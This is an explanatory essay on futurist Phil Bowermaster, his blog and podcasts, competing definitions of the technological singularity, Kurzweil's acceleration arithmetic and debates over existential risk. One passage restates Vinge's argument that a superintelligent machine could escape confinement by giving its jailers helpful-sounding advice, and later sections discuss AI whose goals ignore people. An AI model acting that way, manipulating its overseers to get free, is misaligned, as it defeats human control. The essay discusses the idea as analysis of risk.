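# Phil Bowermaster's optimistic view of the technological singularity and accelerating change

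## Who is Phil Bowermaster, and what did The Speculist mean by the singularity?

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which technology, usually through smarter-than-human intelligence, changes the world faster or further than people can foresee. Mathematicians, computer scientists and inventors supplied the theory, and in the 2000s much of the popular discussion took place on blogs and podcasts. Phil Bowermaster, a futurist living near Denver, founded The Speculist, a blog about emerging technology, and hosted its podcast, FastForward Radio, with Stephen Gordon. At the start of 2012 the two men continued the blog and podcast under a new name, The World Transformed. Bowermaster was hopeful about where technology was heading, while some others in the debate feared human extinction.

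### The Speculist and its successor

The main facts of his career come from a biography in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board*. The foundation is a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. It lists Bowermaster as the founder of The Speculist and one of its two principal contributors. It names Gordon only as co-host of the weekly podcast, though he is presumably the other contributor. The biography has no date and no founding year for the blog. It does list Bowermaster as a member of the World Transhumanist Association, which renamed itself Humanity+ in 2008, so The Speculist was probably running before then. (Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing.)

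Bowermaster took a master's degree in technical communication at the University of Colorado at Denver and worked for two decades in telecommunications and IT, with no AI research in that record. At the time of the biography, he was the worldwide product marketing manager for Sybase IQ, a database product. He wrote on a range of subjects, in pieces such as "Methuselah Yeast", "The Three Goals of Robotics", "Mind Reading Now Possible?" and "Unlikely Terminator Plot Lines", and co-wrote a series called "Better All The Time". The Lifeboat Foundation describes the blog as putting "a generally positive spin on the future", and says his mission as a futurist was to make people aware of the possibilities of the age and to help bring a few of them about. He pursued the first aim through blogging, podcasting and speaking, and the second by joining organisations including the Foresight Nanotech Institute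 and the Global Futures Network, which he founded with the futurist John Smart.

Bowermaster is a populariser and an interviewer, so his programmes are limited evidence of his own opinions. *FastForward Radio by The Speculist Puts Socrates In The Spot* (Danaylov, 2012) describes a typical appearance from the guest's side. Nikola Danaylov, who ran his own singularity blog and podcast, spent an hour telling Bowermaster and Gordon how he had started them and trying out his own thesis for a possible book, that "technology is a magnifying mirror". An episode like this is good evidence of the hosts' interests but weak evidence of their conclusions.

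The author note on Bowermaster's later site presents him as a speaker with more than 25 years' experience of writing about emerging technologies, who helps leaders develop strategies for "managing accelerating change". He therefore has some commercial stake in his audience believing that change is accelerating. That doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to look for the arguments that support his claims.

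At the end of 2011, the morning after the final edition of FastForward Radio, Bowermaster announced a new series for January 2012, The World Transformed. He said that the blog would take the same name and move to the same site, which he and his colleagues had already used for special series. The last of those had ended more than a year before, and he thought the site was too good a resource to leave idle. He asked readers to think of the new venture as the sequel to both the blog and FastForward Radio.

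The old name was still in use nearly a year after the supposed end, in Danaylov's account, dated 6 December 2012, of his interview on "FastForward Radio by the Speculist". The successor was still running in August 2018, when the podcast directory Chartable lists one episode on the odds that the Loch Ness monster exists and another on aliens, designer babies and a "robo-apocalypse". The author box in *How Good Can It Get?*, an episode on whether the universe has an optimal configuration, credits Bowermaster with 523 articles on the site.

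In the episode "Speculist Essentials", Bowermaster, Gordon and a third host, Michael D., each named the film or television show, novel, nonfiction book, website, event and person that had most shaped them as Speculists, and audience members did the same. The published note lists the categories but not the answers. Two of the six are for fiction, which suggests that the hosts counted stories among the serious influences on their thinking.

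### Three meanings of one word

By the time The Speculist closed, "singularity" had become a loose term. In *Hear that?*, a post insisting that the singularity was coming, Dvorsky (2011) noted how many definitions were in use. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who had founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, made the most useful attempt to sort them in 2007. He divided believers into three schools, each with a core claim and a bolder, strong claim. The post *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?* reproduces his scheme.

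Yudkowsky called one school Accelerating Change. Its core claim is that people wrongly expect the future to bring about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes. Technological change feeds on itself, so it is faster now than it was 500 years ago, and was faster then than 5,000 years ago. The strong claim adds that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when a given technology, including artificial intelligence, will arrive. Yudkowsky's examples of the school were John Smart, Bowermaster's partner in the Global Futures Network, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose law of accelerating returns is the best-known version of the thesis. Williams's review of Kurzweil's book, *The Singularity Is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, quotes his definition of the singularity as a coming period when technology changes so fast, and with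 such deep effects, that it leaves human life "irreversibly transformed". This definition is based on the pace and depth of change and doesn't mention superhuman machines, though they may well be involved.

The Event Horizon school holds that human brains have produced all social and technological progress for a hundred thousand years, and that the future will become different in kind once something smarter takes over. Yudkowsky credited the idea to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, and the founding text is a talk Vinge gave at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might appear: computers could become "awake", large networks could do so together with their users, interfaces could become so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, or biology could improve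 the brain itself. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge argued for the horizon by analogy. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection works. Humans can ask "what if?" and simulate the answer in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations at much higher speed would be as far from us as we are from the lower animals, and our old models of the world would stop working. Vinge thought science-fiction writers had noticed this first. They had once set their galactic empires millions of years ahead, but when they extrapolated carefully, they now hit what he called "an opaque wall across the future", much closer to the present.

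The strong form of the claim is that the future beyond the singularity is absolutely unpredictable, because knowing what a superhuman mind would do requires being at least as smart. Yudkowsky illustrated this with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. To know where it would move, you would have to play at its level. But a player who can't guess any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict with great confidence that it will beat him. We can therefore know something about an outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it, and much of the later argument about whether the outcome of the singularity would be good or bad depends on that distinction.

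The third school, Intelligence Explosion, goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, writing in 1965. Vinge quotes the central passage, in which Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, but no one did.

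Yudkowsky's strong version compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each improvement in a machine's intelligence leads on average to *k* further improvements of similar size. If *k* is 0.9, one improvement produces ten in total, counting itself (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on), and then the process dies out. If *k* is 1.1, each round is bigger than the one before, and the fiftieth brings more than a hundred improvements. Good's argument establishes that a loop exists, but not that *k* stays above one, since each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Vinge took the possibility of a stall seriously. He wrote that if people proved unable to automate the design work behind better hardware, performance would level off and nothing would ever "wake up". The result would look like a golden age, but it would also be an end of progress.

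Vinge only partly fits the category Yudkowsky gave him. He used the steady improvement of computer hardware to date the singularity, which is an accelerating-change argument, and Good's loop to explain why it would be sudden. The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken in the 1950s of ever-accelerating progress approaching "some essential singularity", but Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, there would only be a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed.

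He was not cheerful about it either. He thought Good had stopped short of the most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not be humanity's tool any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He doubted that people could keep it locked up, because a machine that thinks a million times faster than its jailers would have years of its own time to find helpful-sounding advice that would also set it free. He doubted that laws would stop anyone from building it, because each step brings such a large economic and military advantage that a ban would only leave that step to someone else. He listed human extinction among the possible results. Instead of prevention, he offered some influence over the starting conditions. He was drawn to intelligence amplification, in which people and computers improve as a team, and thought it would probably be easier than pure AI.

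The core claims of the three schools can all be true together, but the strong claims conflict. The strong form of Accelerating Change includes dated forecasts of events that Event Horizon says cannot be predicted, and an intelligence explosion need not follow a smooth curve. A person can also accept one core claim and reject another. For example, an engineer who has watched computing get cheaper for thirty years might expect that to continue, along with similar progress in gene sequencing and solar power. She accepts accelerating change but rejects the intelligence explosion, because she thinks each round of improvement depends on slow physical construction as well as thought. A better chip design is of little use until somebody spends several years building a factory for it.

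A singularitarian is a person who expects a singularity and thinks people should act to bring about a good one. The young Yudkowsky was an extreme case. According to Arc, he set up the Singularity Institute in 2000 hoping to bring on the singularity, two years after declaring that his first allegiance was to the Singularity and not to humanity. He later decided that AI was an existential risk and turned to what he called Friendly AI, a powerful AI built to have goals that are good for humanity.

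### Which singularity did Bowermaster mean?

Bowermaster and Gordon used the word "singularity" freely and somewhat playfully. They customarily marked the Fourth of July with a "Declaration of Singularity" show. One year they missed it, and Bowermaster offered a "Declaration of Awesomeness" for Bastille Day instead, saying there had never been a better time to create or experience the awesome. In another year, the Declaration was the first topic listed for a holiday edition of The World Transformed with the novelist PJ Manney, a former chair of Humanity+. The notes to these shows don't define the term. The nearest thing to a definition in Bowermaster's own words is the statement of purpose for The World Transformed.

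In that statement, Bowermaster says a convergence of emerging technologies is at the heart of "the greatest period of transformation in human history". He writes that the world is changing in ways that are hard to predict and sometimes hard even to imagine. He says accelerating technological change "may soon alter our world beyond recognition", and adds that "maybe that's a good thing".

This statement mostly uses the accelerating-change meaning of the singularity. It is close to Kurzweil's definition, with speed as the cause and a transformed world as the result. It also slightly resembles Vinge's view, but "difficult to predict" is much weaker than Vinge's image of an opaque wall, and Bowermaster, who made a weekly programme about the future, can hardly have thought the subject closed to discussion. The statement doesn't mention an intelligence explosion, a smarter-than-human mind or a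 machine designing its successor. By Vinge's standard, a world altered beyond recognition without superhuman intellect would not have reached the Singularity.

Bowermaster leaves open whether the change will be continuous or sudden, what he means by "soon", and whether people will still be directing events when it arrives. The last question matters most for an optimist, and his "maybe" could cover either answer. If change merely accelerates, people stay involved and can correct their mistakes, though with less and less time to do it. If Good was right, nearly everything depends on the machine being docile, and a general confidence in human ingenuity is not much help.

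## Why did he expect change to accelerate, and when did he expect the singularity?

Bowermaster took his figure for how far technology might advance the world this century from Ray Kurzweil. In a programme note for The World Transformed, he told listeners that Kurzweil was "on the record predicting that humanity will move forward 20,000 years" by 2100, and asked whether that was really possible. Bowermaster's notes contain no theory of acceleration of his own, so the reasoning behind the figure is Kurzweil's.

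### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that most forecasters wrongly assume change will continue at today's rate. They judge its pace by the last few years, and a short piece of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. One of his examples is the Human Genome Project. Early critics calculated from the scanning speed of the day that it would take thousands of years, but scanning kept getting faster and the fifteen-year project finished slightly early.

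The law is a claim about feedback. Engineers use the best computers they have to design the next ones, so each improvement helps the next arrive sooner. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on developing it, which speeds up progress again. Progress with any single method follows an S-curve, slow at first, then rapid, then flat. Kurzweil argued that a new method takes over as the old one reaches its limit. In computing he counted five so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, applies only to the last of these. He expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to take over.

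His best evidence is a graph of how much computing speed $1,000 would buy, based on 49 famous calculators and computers. That speed doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he was writing, so the rate of exponential growth was itself rising.

Kurzweil reproduces this pattern with a small model. Let *V* be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that *W* builds up at a rate proportional to *V*. Together these mean that knowledge grows in proportion to how much of it there already is, which gives ordinary exponential growth. He then lets total spending on computers grow exponentially as well, and the growth rate itself starts to climb. He calls the result double exponential growth. (His final formula has a slip in it. It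 simplifies to an exponent that grows with the square of time, which is slower than a double exponential, although his equations do give a double exponential when solved correctly.)

Beyond computers, Kurzweil claims that the overall rate of technical progress doubles about every decade. His evidence for this is a list of milestones, with no unit of measurement like calculations per dollar. The first technological steps, such as fire and the wheel, took tens of thousands of years. By the year 1000 a fundamental change of method took a century or two, and by 2001 it took a few years. The list makes acceleration plausible, but it is too imprecise to establish a doubling time of ten years.

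### Twenty thousand years in a century

The figure that Bowermaster quoted follows from that doubling time. Call the rate of progress in 2000 one year of progress per calendar year. If the rate doubles every decade, it reaches 2 in 2010, 4 in 2020 and 1,024 in 2100. Counting each decade at the rate it closes with gives

10 × (2 + 4 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

Counting each decade at its opening rate gives half as much, 10 × (1 + 2 + ... + 512) = 10,230 years. If the rate rises smoothly, as Kurzweil supposes, the total lies between the two, at about 14,760 years. Kurzweil seems to have used closing rates elsewhere. When a Nobel prizewinner told a panel that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away, Kurzweil replied that a hundred years' progress at the current rate would take only 25 calendar years. Closing rates give that figure, since 10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 100. With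 smooth growth, 25 years would bring only 67 years' worth of progress at the current rate, and a hundred years' worth would take about 30 years.

These corrections don't weaken the argument much, since 15,000 years would be about as startling as 20,000. The doubling time matters far more, because if the rate of progress doubled every twenty years instead of every ten, the century would bring about 900 years of progress. On Kurzweil's assumption, half of the total arrives in the 2090s, so the early decades can't do much to confirm it.

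To give his listeners a sense of scale, Bowermaster looked back 20,000 years, to a time 12,000 years before agriculture, and asked whether people might "cover the same distance in the next century". This greatly understates Kurzweil's claim. Kurzweil measured his 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, which was much faster than the rate in the past. By that measure, he put the twentieth century at about 25 years of progress. He also thought that its first twenty years had brought more progress than the nineteenth century, and the nineteenth more than the nine centuries before it. On those figures, all the progress since about the year 900 comes to less than 75 years, so 20,000 years of it would cover the distance from the Ice Age to the present many times over.

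### Growth without infinity

Exponential growth never reaches infinity, although the word "singularity" suggests that something does. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical chapter on Kurzweil, traces the name to the point where a mathematical function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity, and identifies the function here as the rate of progress. If a quantity *x* grows exponentially, in proportion to its size, then dx/dt = kx and x = x₀eᵏᵗ, which is finite at every date. The same is true of Kurzweil's double exponential.

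Growth in proportion to the *square* of the quantity is different. If dx/dt = kx², then 1/x falls at the steady rate k. It starts at 1/x₀ and reaches zero at t = 1/(kx₀), and at that moment *x* is infinite. Suppose both quantities start at 1 and grow at first by 1% a year:

| Years elapsed | dx/dt = kx | dx/dt = kx² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 90 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 99 | 2.69 | 100 |
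| 100 | 2.72 | infinite |

In the left-hand column, every doubling takes 69 years. In the right-hand column, the first doubling takes 50 years and each one after that takes half as long as the one before (25 years, then 12.5), so an endless series of doublings fits into a century.

Which equation applies depends on how hard each improvement is to find. Harris also describes Good's loop of self-improvement in a summary of the philosopher David Thorstad's paper "Against the singularity hypothesis". The loop is compatible with both equations and with a third, dx/dt = k√x, where growth speeds up in absolute terms but the percentage gain keeps shrinking.

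Kurzweil wrote that "the growth rates remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large", and that the break would appear only from the limited point of view of present-day humans. His singularity therefore depends on people's ability to keep up with change. An exponential curve also has no special point where it turns upwards. Where it looks nearly vertical depends on the scale of the graph, so anyone who wants to date the singularity needs some other measure.

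### Bowermaster's signs of acceleration

Bowermaster mostly pointed to particular technologies. In one episode of The World Transformed, he and Gordon picked three which, he wrote, had "an excellent chance of changing everything about our world". One was Google's use of deep learning, the training of many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data. Bowermaster predicted that it would transform web search and how people deal with computers, and that it "might bring about the biggest change of all". He didn't say what that change was, but since he hosted an annual Declaration of Singularity, he probably meant machine intelligence at or above the human level. It was a good pick, since the leading AI systems of the 2020s all use deep learning.

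Another episode, probably from 2017 or soon after, covered early-stage technologies that might become dominant over the next ten years. Bowermaster opened with Twitter, which had been "barely a thing" outside a small group of geeks ten years earlier and had since become a cornerstone of how society communicates. Kurzweil had used the early internet as a similar example. The general public didn't notice when it grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes over two years in the 1980s, but everyone noticed a decade later when it grew at the same rate, from 20 million to 80 million nodes in two years.

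Such examples explain well why technologies take people by surprise. They are weaker evidence of acceleration, because one case of fast adoption shows only that change can be fast. To show that change is getting faster, Bowermaster would have needed to compare Twitter's adoption with that of, say, the telephone or television at the same stage.

He also had doubts about forecasting that don't fit well with smooth curves. In a show from the Speculist years, first broadcast on 21 April 2008, he, Gordon and Michael Darling discussed past visions of the future that had turned out "bizarrely wrong", according to The World Transformed's *Past Futures and Weird Futures, Best of TWT* (2008). Their first topic was Futurama, General Motors' exhibit at the 1939 New York World's Fair. For another episode, Bowermaster asked how anyone could know the future when our knowledge of the present is "so woefully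 inadequate". He introduced a discussion of recent developments by saying that some seemed to bring the hoped-for future closer and others to make it more remote, so he evidently thought the timetable could slip.

### The date

Bowermaster gave no year for the singularity in any of these notes. He came closest in *Declaration of Singularity 2014*, the note for his Fourth of July show that year, where he compared his declaration with the one of 1776 and observed that one of the two events, the singularity, "has yet to happen". He then asked whether recent headlines about self-driving cars and the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, called for changes to the text or for a new declaration. His statement of purpose gives the timing only as "may soon". His one precise number, the 87 years he gave for Kurzweil's 20,000 years of progress, is just the number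 of years left in the century, which suggests that he wrote it in 2013.

Kurzweil was far more definite. *Machines of Loving Grace* reports his predictions that AI will match people at every task by 2029 and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. He calls the second event the singularity. He kept both dates in a June 2024 interview with Science Friday, a US radio programme, but said the first event might come sooner.

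The dates come largely from projections of computing power. In 2001 Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity as 100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 calculations a second, or 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He projected that $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023, and the capacity of the whole human race around 2049. He pointed out that a bad estimate of the brain's capacity would hardly change the dates. If computing power doubles every year, a thousandfold error moves them by only ten years.

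Kurzweil also used some judgement in choosing 2045. In AI Impacts' reconstruction, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he decided against the early 2030s because the expansion of intelligence would not yet be profound enough. He settled on the mid-2040s, when the computing capacity produced each year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. The billionfold threshold does not follow from the curve, and a lower one would have given an earlier date.

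Other readers of Kurzweil's book thought his whole timetable was too fast. *The Singularity Is Far*, a reply to the book, accepts that superintelligent AI, molecular nanobots and uploaded brains might exist in a century's time, but considers them less likely than enthusiasts commonly suppose. Bowermaster's "may soon" is compatible with both Kurzweil's dates and considerably later ones, so it is a safer position than Kurzweil's, but it tells his listeners much less about what to prepare for.

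### Objections to the law

Critics can object that Kurzweil chose his examples. His graph shows famous computers, and his list of milestones is bound to cluster near the present because people remember recent inventions in more detail than old ones. He replies that the same pattern appears in many technologies, such as DNA sequencing, computer memory, communications, internet hosts and miniaturisation. But he chose those too, and nearly all of them involve information or very small things. Airliners, by contrast, fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. Carroll, in *What is the Pace of Technological Change?*, looked at microprocessor speeds, gene-sequencing costs and supercomputer performance, the kinds of technology Kurzweil cites, and found the evidence for exponential progress mixed.

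Kurzweil raises the old objection that exponential trends level off, using the example of rabbits in Australia, which multiply until they run out of food and space. He answers that technology draws on resources that are much harder to exhaust, namely the growing power of its own tools and the variety of human ingenuity and market conditions. He says that matter and energy do impose physical limits, but that these are a couple of centuries away. The S-curve of any one method will flatten, and another method will replace it, as has already happened at least four times in computing.

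Four successful handovers from one method to the next are decent evidence that a fifth will come, but weaker evidence that it will come on time. Any gap between methods would delay every date on the curve. Forecasters still need some method, and Peter (2005), in a review of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* with the same title, thought Kurzweil had argued well that extrapolating trends such as Moore's law works better than most alternatives. That seems right for computing power over a decade or two, but it is much less clear for "progress" in general over a century.

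The most serious difficulty is software. A computer with the raw capacity of a brain would not necessarily be able to think, and Kurzweil agreed that the hardware was "a necessary but not sufficient condition". Carroll concluded that hardware would probably be able to simulate a brain before Moore's law ended, which he expected around 2025, so the pace of AI would depend mainly on software. Kurzweil preferred to solve this by copying the brain. Researchers would scan it in ever finer detail and build machines on the same plan. Eventually they would scan it from the inside with robots the size of blood cells, which he thought would be practical by 2030. He added that once one machine had learned a skill, others could download it in seconds.

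Kurzweil also suggested that computers would learn to read during the 2010s and could then work through all the world's literature. This is much closer to what happened. Developers built the large language models of the 2020s by training neural networks on enormous quantities of text, without scanning anyone's brain. Kurzweil was right that developers would create software to use the hardware, though mostly not by the method he had argued for.

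## Why did he expect a good outcome, and who disagreed?

Bowermaster gave his fullest account of his optimism in February 2008, in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Safeguarding Humanity*. (The essay has no byline, but it mentions an interview that "Stephen Gordon and I" were about to do for FastForward Radio.) He wrote that people could now foresee triumphs beyond their wildest dreams, but also many calamities, any of which might wipe out civilisation, the human species or life itself. He admitted that he had spent several years writing about the triumphs while paying less attention to the calamities. But he doubted that the two were separate, because pursuing the triumphs "may ultimately provide us with the tools and resources" to deal with the calamities.

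### The future he hoped for

Enthusiasts for the singularity usually promise longer life, material abundance and greater intelligence. Bowermaster clearly cared about longer life. His personal motto was "live to see it". In one undated episode of The World Transformed, he and Gordon asked whether immortality would need extreme interventions or something more modest. In another, he wondered whether common drugs might extend life significantly.

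The evidence that he hoped for abundance is less direct. For a show about signs that the world was improving, Bowermaster and Gordon picked a news story about productivity. The journalist credited cheap oil, cars and more efficient factories with the strong growth of 1917 to 1973, and predicted another such period from energy cheaper than oil, self-driving cars, AI, robotics and medicines that "restore vitality". In The World Transformed's *Part 1 Amazing Improvements*, guest John Palmer, a coach and speaker, argued that human biases and media habits make people needlessly afraid of the future, when trends in poverty, life expectancy, living standards and violence point to a better one. Bowermaster chose to broadcast these arguments and may well have agreed with them, but a journalist and a guest made them. He doesn't name greater intelligence as one of his own hopes in any of these notes.

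In the 2008 essay, Bowermaster wanted humanity to survive as a species. He also had a less common hope, that "the values, the accomplishments, the sense of purpose" of human life would survive too. He thought this might be the most audacious mission of all.

### A forecast, an attitude or a plan?

An optimist may predict that things will go well, recommend a frame of mind that helps people cope with change, or believe that hopeful people make a good outcome more likely by working for it. A prediction needs evidence about the world, but a frame of mind can be useful even to someone who has no idea what is coming.

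Bowermaster's optimism was mild as a forecast. He said only that "maybe" it would be a good thing if technology altered the world beyond recognition. In another note he asked whether humanity was "on the way up, or on the way out", and left the question open. He came closest to a number in an undated episode on what he called the World Transformed Pareto Optimism Principle. He and Gordon demonstrated it with four stories pointing to "an amazingly bright future" and one that went in a very different direction. The name comes from the Pareto principle, a rule of thumb that about 80% of effects come from 20% of causes, though the hosts seem to have borrowed only the ratio. Because they picked the stories themselves, the four-out-of-five result can't be evidence about the world.

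The author note on his site treats optimism as an attitude, listing it with imagination, empathy and humour as qualities that "can make all the difference" in understanding change and making the most of it. In *What We May Become*, Bowermaster (2013) introduced a discussion of research showing that people predict their own futures badly, and asked how anyone could make the most of a future that "we can't even clearly picture". A hopeful temperament is a reasonable answer, since someone who expects to find something worthwhile in a changed world is more likely to look for it, but hope is not evidence that there is something worthwhile to find.

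The idea that optimists can improve the odds fits his own writing best. In the Lifeboat Foundation essay he reversed his motto, saying that people should strive to live to see the future but perhaps also needed to work out how to "see it…to live", meaning that survival might depend on foresight. He returned to the theme ten years later in The World Transformed's *Save the Billionaires!* (2018), an episode about the essay "Survival of the Richest". The essay's author had expected to give a conference talk but instead met a few billionaires who wanted advice on protecting themselves from some future catastrophe. He concluded that, despite their wealth and power, they didn't believe they could affect the future. Bowermaster, by contrast, had said that he wanted to help bring about a few of the age's possibilities.

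### How he treated danger

In *What Are You Scared Of?*, a 2013 episode, Bowermaster said that an era of profound opportunity "can't help but also be one of tremendous risks". His examples were climate change, killer viruses, economic collapse, really bad storms and a zombie apocalypse. He asked what worried his listeners and, "more importantly", what they were doing about it. The list mixes a joke with serious dangers, does not distinguish a recession from extinction, and leaves out artificial intelligence.

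AI did come up in an undated episode about an article in *The Economist* that argued for moving forward cautiously with it. Bowermaster told his audience that the world had clearly changed if *The Economist* was publishing a piece on artificial general intelligence that took the idea seriously and pointed out the risks. He was evidently pleased that a respectable magazine was now covering his subject. In his note, he doesn't say whether he thought the risks were large.

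He was more specific about biology. A reader of the 2008 essay complained that the Lifeboat Foundation was a society of Luddites and that "the only way to safeguard humanity against technology is with better technology". Bowermaster told the reader to stop skimming and pointed out that he had just said something similar. A later comment, apparently also his, defended three of the foundation's proposals: DNA synthesis labs would screen orders for dangerous gene sequences, the labs would share standard watch lists, and scientists with doubts about an experiment could call a confidential hotline. The commenter sarcastically compared such "repressive" rules to making surgeons wash their hands. If the comment is his, Bowermaster was willing to accept some regulation of research, at least where the burden was small and the danger was easy to explain.

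### Singularitarians who feared the default

Some people who shared Bowermaster's hopes thought a good outcome would happen only if somebody engineered it. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, was one of them. According to *The Misfit Prodigy*, a 2025 profile, Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and was studying existential risks by 2001, when he wrote that nanotechnology and machine intelligence could interfere with humanity's ascent to a transhuman future. Bowermaster was a member of the association.

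In his 2002 paper "Existential Risks", Bostrom argued that people usually manage danger by trial and error, seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it. This works for earthquakes and even world wars, but nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it. He thought it would be misguided to put the total risk below 25%. Like Bowermaster, he thought technology could supply defences, but he wasn't confident they would arrive in time. He wanted governments and researchers to speed up protective technologies and hold back dangerous ones, so that each defence would exist before the threat did.

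Bostrom's fears came partly from expecting more of the future than most people do. He counted lost potential as an existential risk alongside extinction. Émile Torres, a critic of transhumanism, argues in a conversation with Sirius, *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, that existential risk originally meant anything that might stop people from creating a posthuman civilisation. Torres says people had worried about extinction before, but the new definition included an idea of a desirable future. Bostrom's later paper *The Future of Humanity* sorts the possibilities into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. Under his 2002 definition, a permanent plateau could count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone lived comfortably.

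Yudkowsky, whose Friendly AI project began in the same fear, made the case about machines in a 2008 chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". One error he describes is the giant cheesecake fallacy. A superintelligence could build cheesecakes the size of cities, so someone concludes that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. This leaves out the motive, as does the argument that a superintelligence could cure ageing and therefore will. Yudkowsky thought that the range of possible minds was enormous and that very few would care about people unless their designers had made them care. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a powerful AI told to improve the output of a paperclip factory. It has no ill will towards anyone, but it pursues paperclips at the expense of everything else. Yudkowsky also thought that a well-designed AI could help with most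 other dangers, hence "positive" in his title. This is Bowermaster's argument about tools, except that it depends almost entirely on one tool, which engineers must get right before it becomes too powerful to correct.

The two camps were clearly on friendly terms, and Michael Anissimov had ties to both. *Michael Anissimov on Singularity Without Compromise* (Socrates, 2010; Socrates is Danaylov's pen name) describes him as media director of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute and a fundraiser for the Lifeboat Foundation, who had written the blog Accelerating Future since 2006. Bowermaster and Gordon interviewed him and Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, in 2008 at Convergence 08, an informal conference in Mountain View, California. The hosts fit as many people as they could into an hour, so nobody can have had long to argue. Bowermaster reposted the recording nine years later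 as "interesting ideas from interesting people".

Anissimov feared extinction but was also zealous about the singularity. *The New Atlantis*, a journal of technology and society critical of transhumanism, followed his blog closely. A post from about 2011 says he asked readers to give at least 5% of their income to a network for reducing existential risk, or to find a job through it. The next day he attacked the novelist Charles Stross for suggesting that governments might have reason to regulate AI research heavily. He wrote that he and his allies would do "whatever it takes, within reason, to get a positive Singularity", and would move to another country if one shut them down. The New Atlantis compared this to Marx's communism, a goal that nobody can describe but everybody must reach, and predicted that "within reason" would soon mean "by any means necessary". Other thinkers focused on risk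 favored regulation. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, reads Bostrom's book of the same name as a case for heavy regulation of advanced AI, perhaps restricting the work to a small set of government-approved researchers.

### Why good news can't settle the question

Suppose 100 new technologies arrive, of which 80 are simply good and each of the other 20 carries an independent 1% chance of irreversible ruin. The chance of escaping ruin is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Even though four developments in five are good, as in the Pareto episode, there is nearly a one-in-five chance of losing everything, including the benefits of the 80.

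Accelerating change makes this worse. If ten times as many technologies arrive in the same proportions, 200 of them are dangerous, and the chance of escaping disaster drops to 0.99²⁰⁰, about 13%. Nobody would see this coming from Palmer's trends, because poverty could keep falling and life expectancy keep rising until the day one of the dangers struck. The real Pareto principle fits the pessimists' view, because if a few causes produce most of the effects, the one bad story could matter more than the four good ones combined.

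For Bowermaster to be right in the same example, some of the 80 good technologies would have to be defences against the dangers. If they cut each danger from 1% to 0.1%, the chance of escape rises to 0.999²⁰, or about 98%. But the defences have to come before the dangers and match them. Faster vaccine production, for example, would help greatly against a killer virus but not against a badly designed AI.

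An optimist can also reply that people die while a life-saving technology is delayed. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year. If a new technology would prevent all of those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, each year of delay would lead to 60 million deaths, while each percentage point of extinction risk would lead to 80 million on average. Delay would then save lives overall only if it cut the risk by more than three-quarters of a percentage point per year. Halving the 18% risk in the example would justify waiting up to twelve years, but not fifty.

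That calculation includes only people already alive. Bostrom did a similar one in a 2003 paper, "Astronomical Waste", that included the vast number of people who might live later if humanity settled other star systems. He found that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of more than ten million years. How much caution is justified therefore depends heavily on whether people who don't yet exist count as much as those who do.

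In 2008 Bowermaster suggested that new technology might supply the defences, which is half of the optimist's reply, but he didn't say which technologies he meant or whether they would come in time. He doesn't seem to have made the other half of the reply, that delaying technology causes deaths. His motto "Live to see it" suggests this argument, since it expresses a wish for the future to arrive within one's own lifetime, but he used it to encourage people and not to oppose caution.

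### The quarrel with The New Atlantis

Bostrom and Yudkowsky doubted that people would reach the transhumanist goal safely, while writers at *The New Atlantis* doubted that it was worth reaching. Charles Rubin, a political scientist at Duquesne University, and Ari Schulman founded the journal's Futurisms blog to criticise what its tagline called "the project to reengineer humanity". According to First Things' *Critiquing the Project to Reengineer Humanity*, they thought futurists were worth debunking, whether or not they were fringe, because futurist ideas had some connection to the central aims of modern science.

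Sometime before The Speculist closed, Bowermaster attacked a blog at The New Atlantis. Its writers replied in *The Crisis of Everyday Life* that he had "fired a volley across our bow" and that his post contained "a few misrepresentations". The blog's general case is easiest to follow in Rubin's longer work, while Bowermaster's side has to be pieced together from his other writing.

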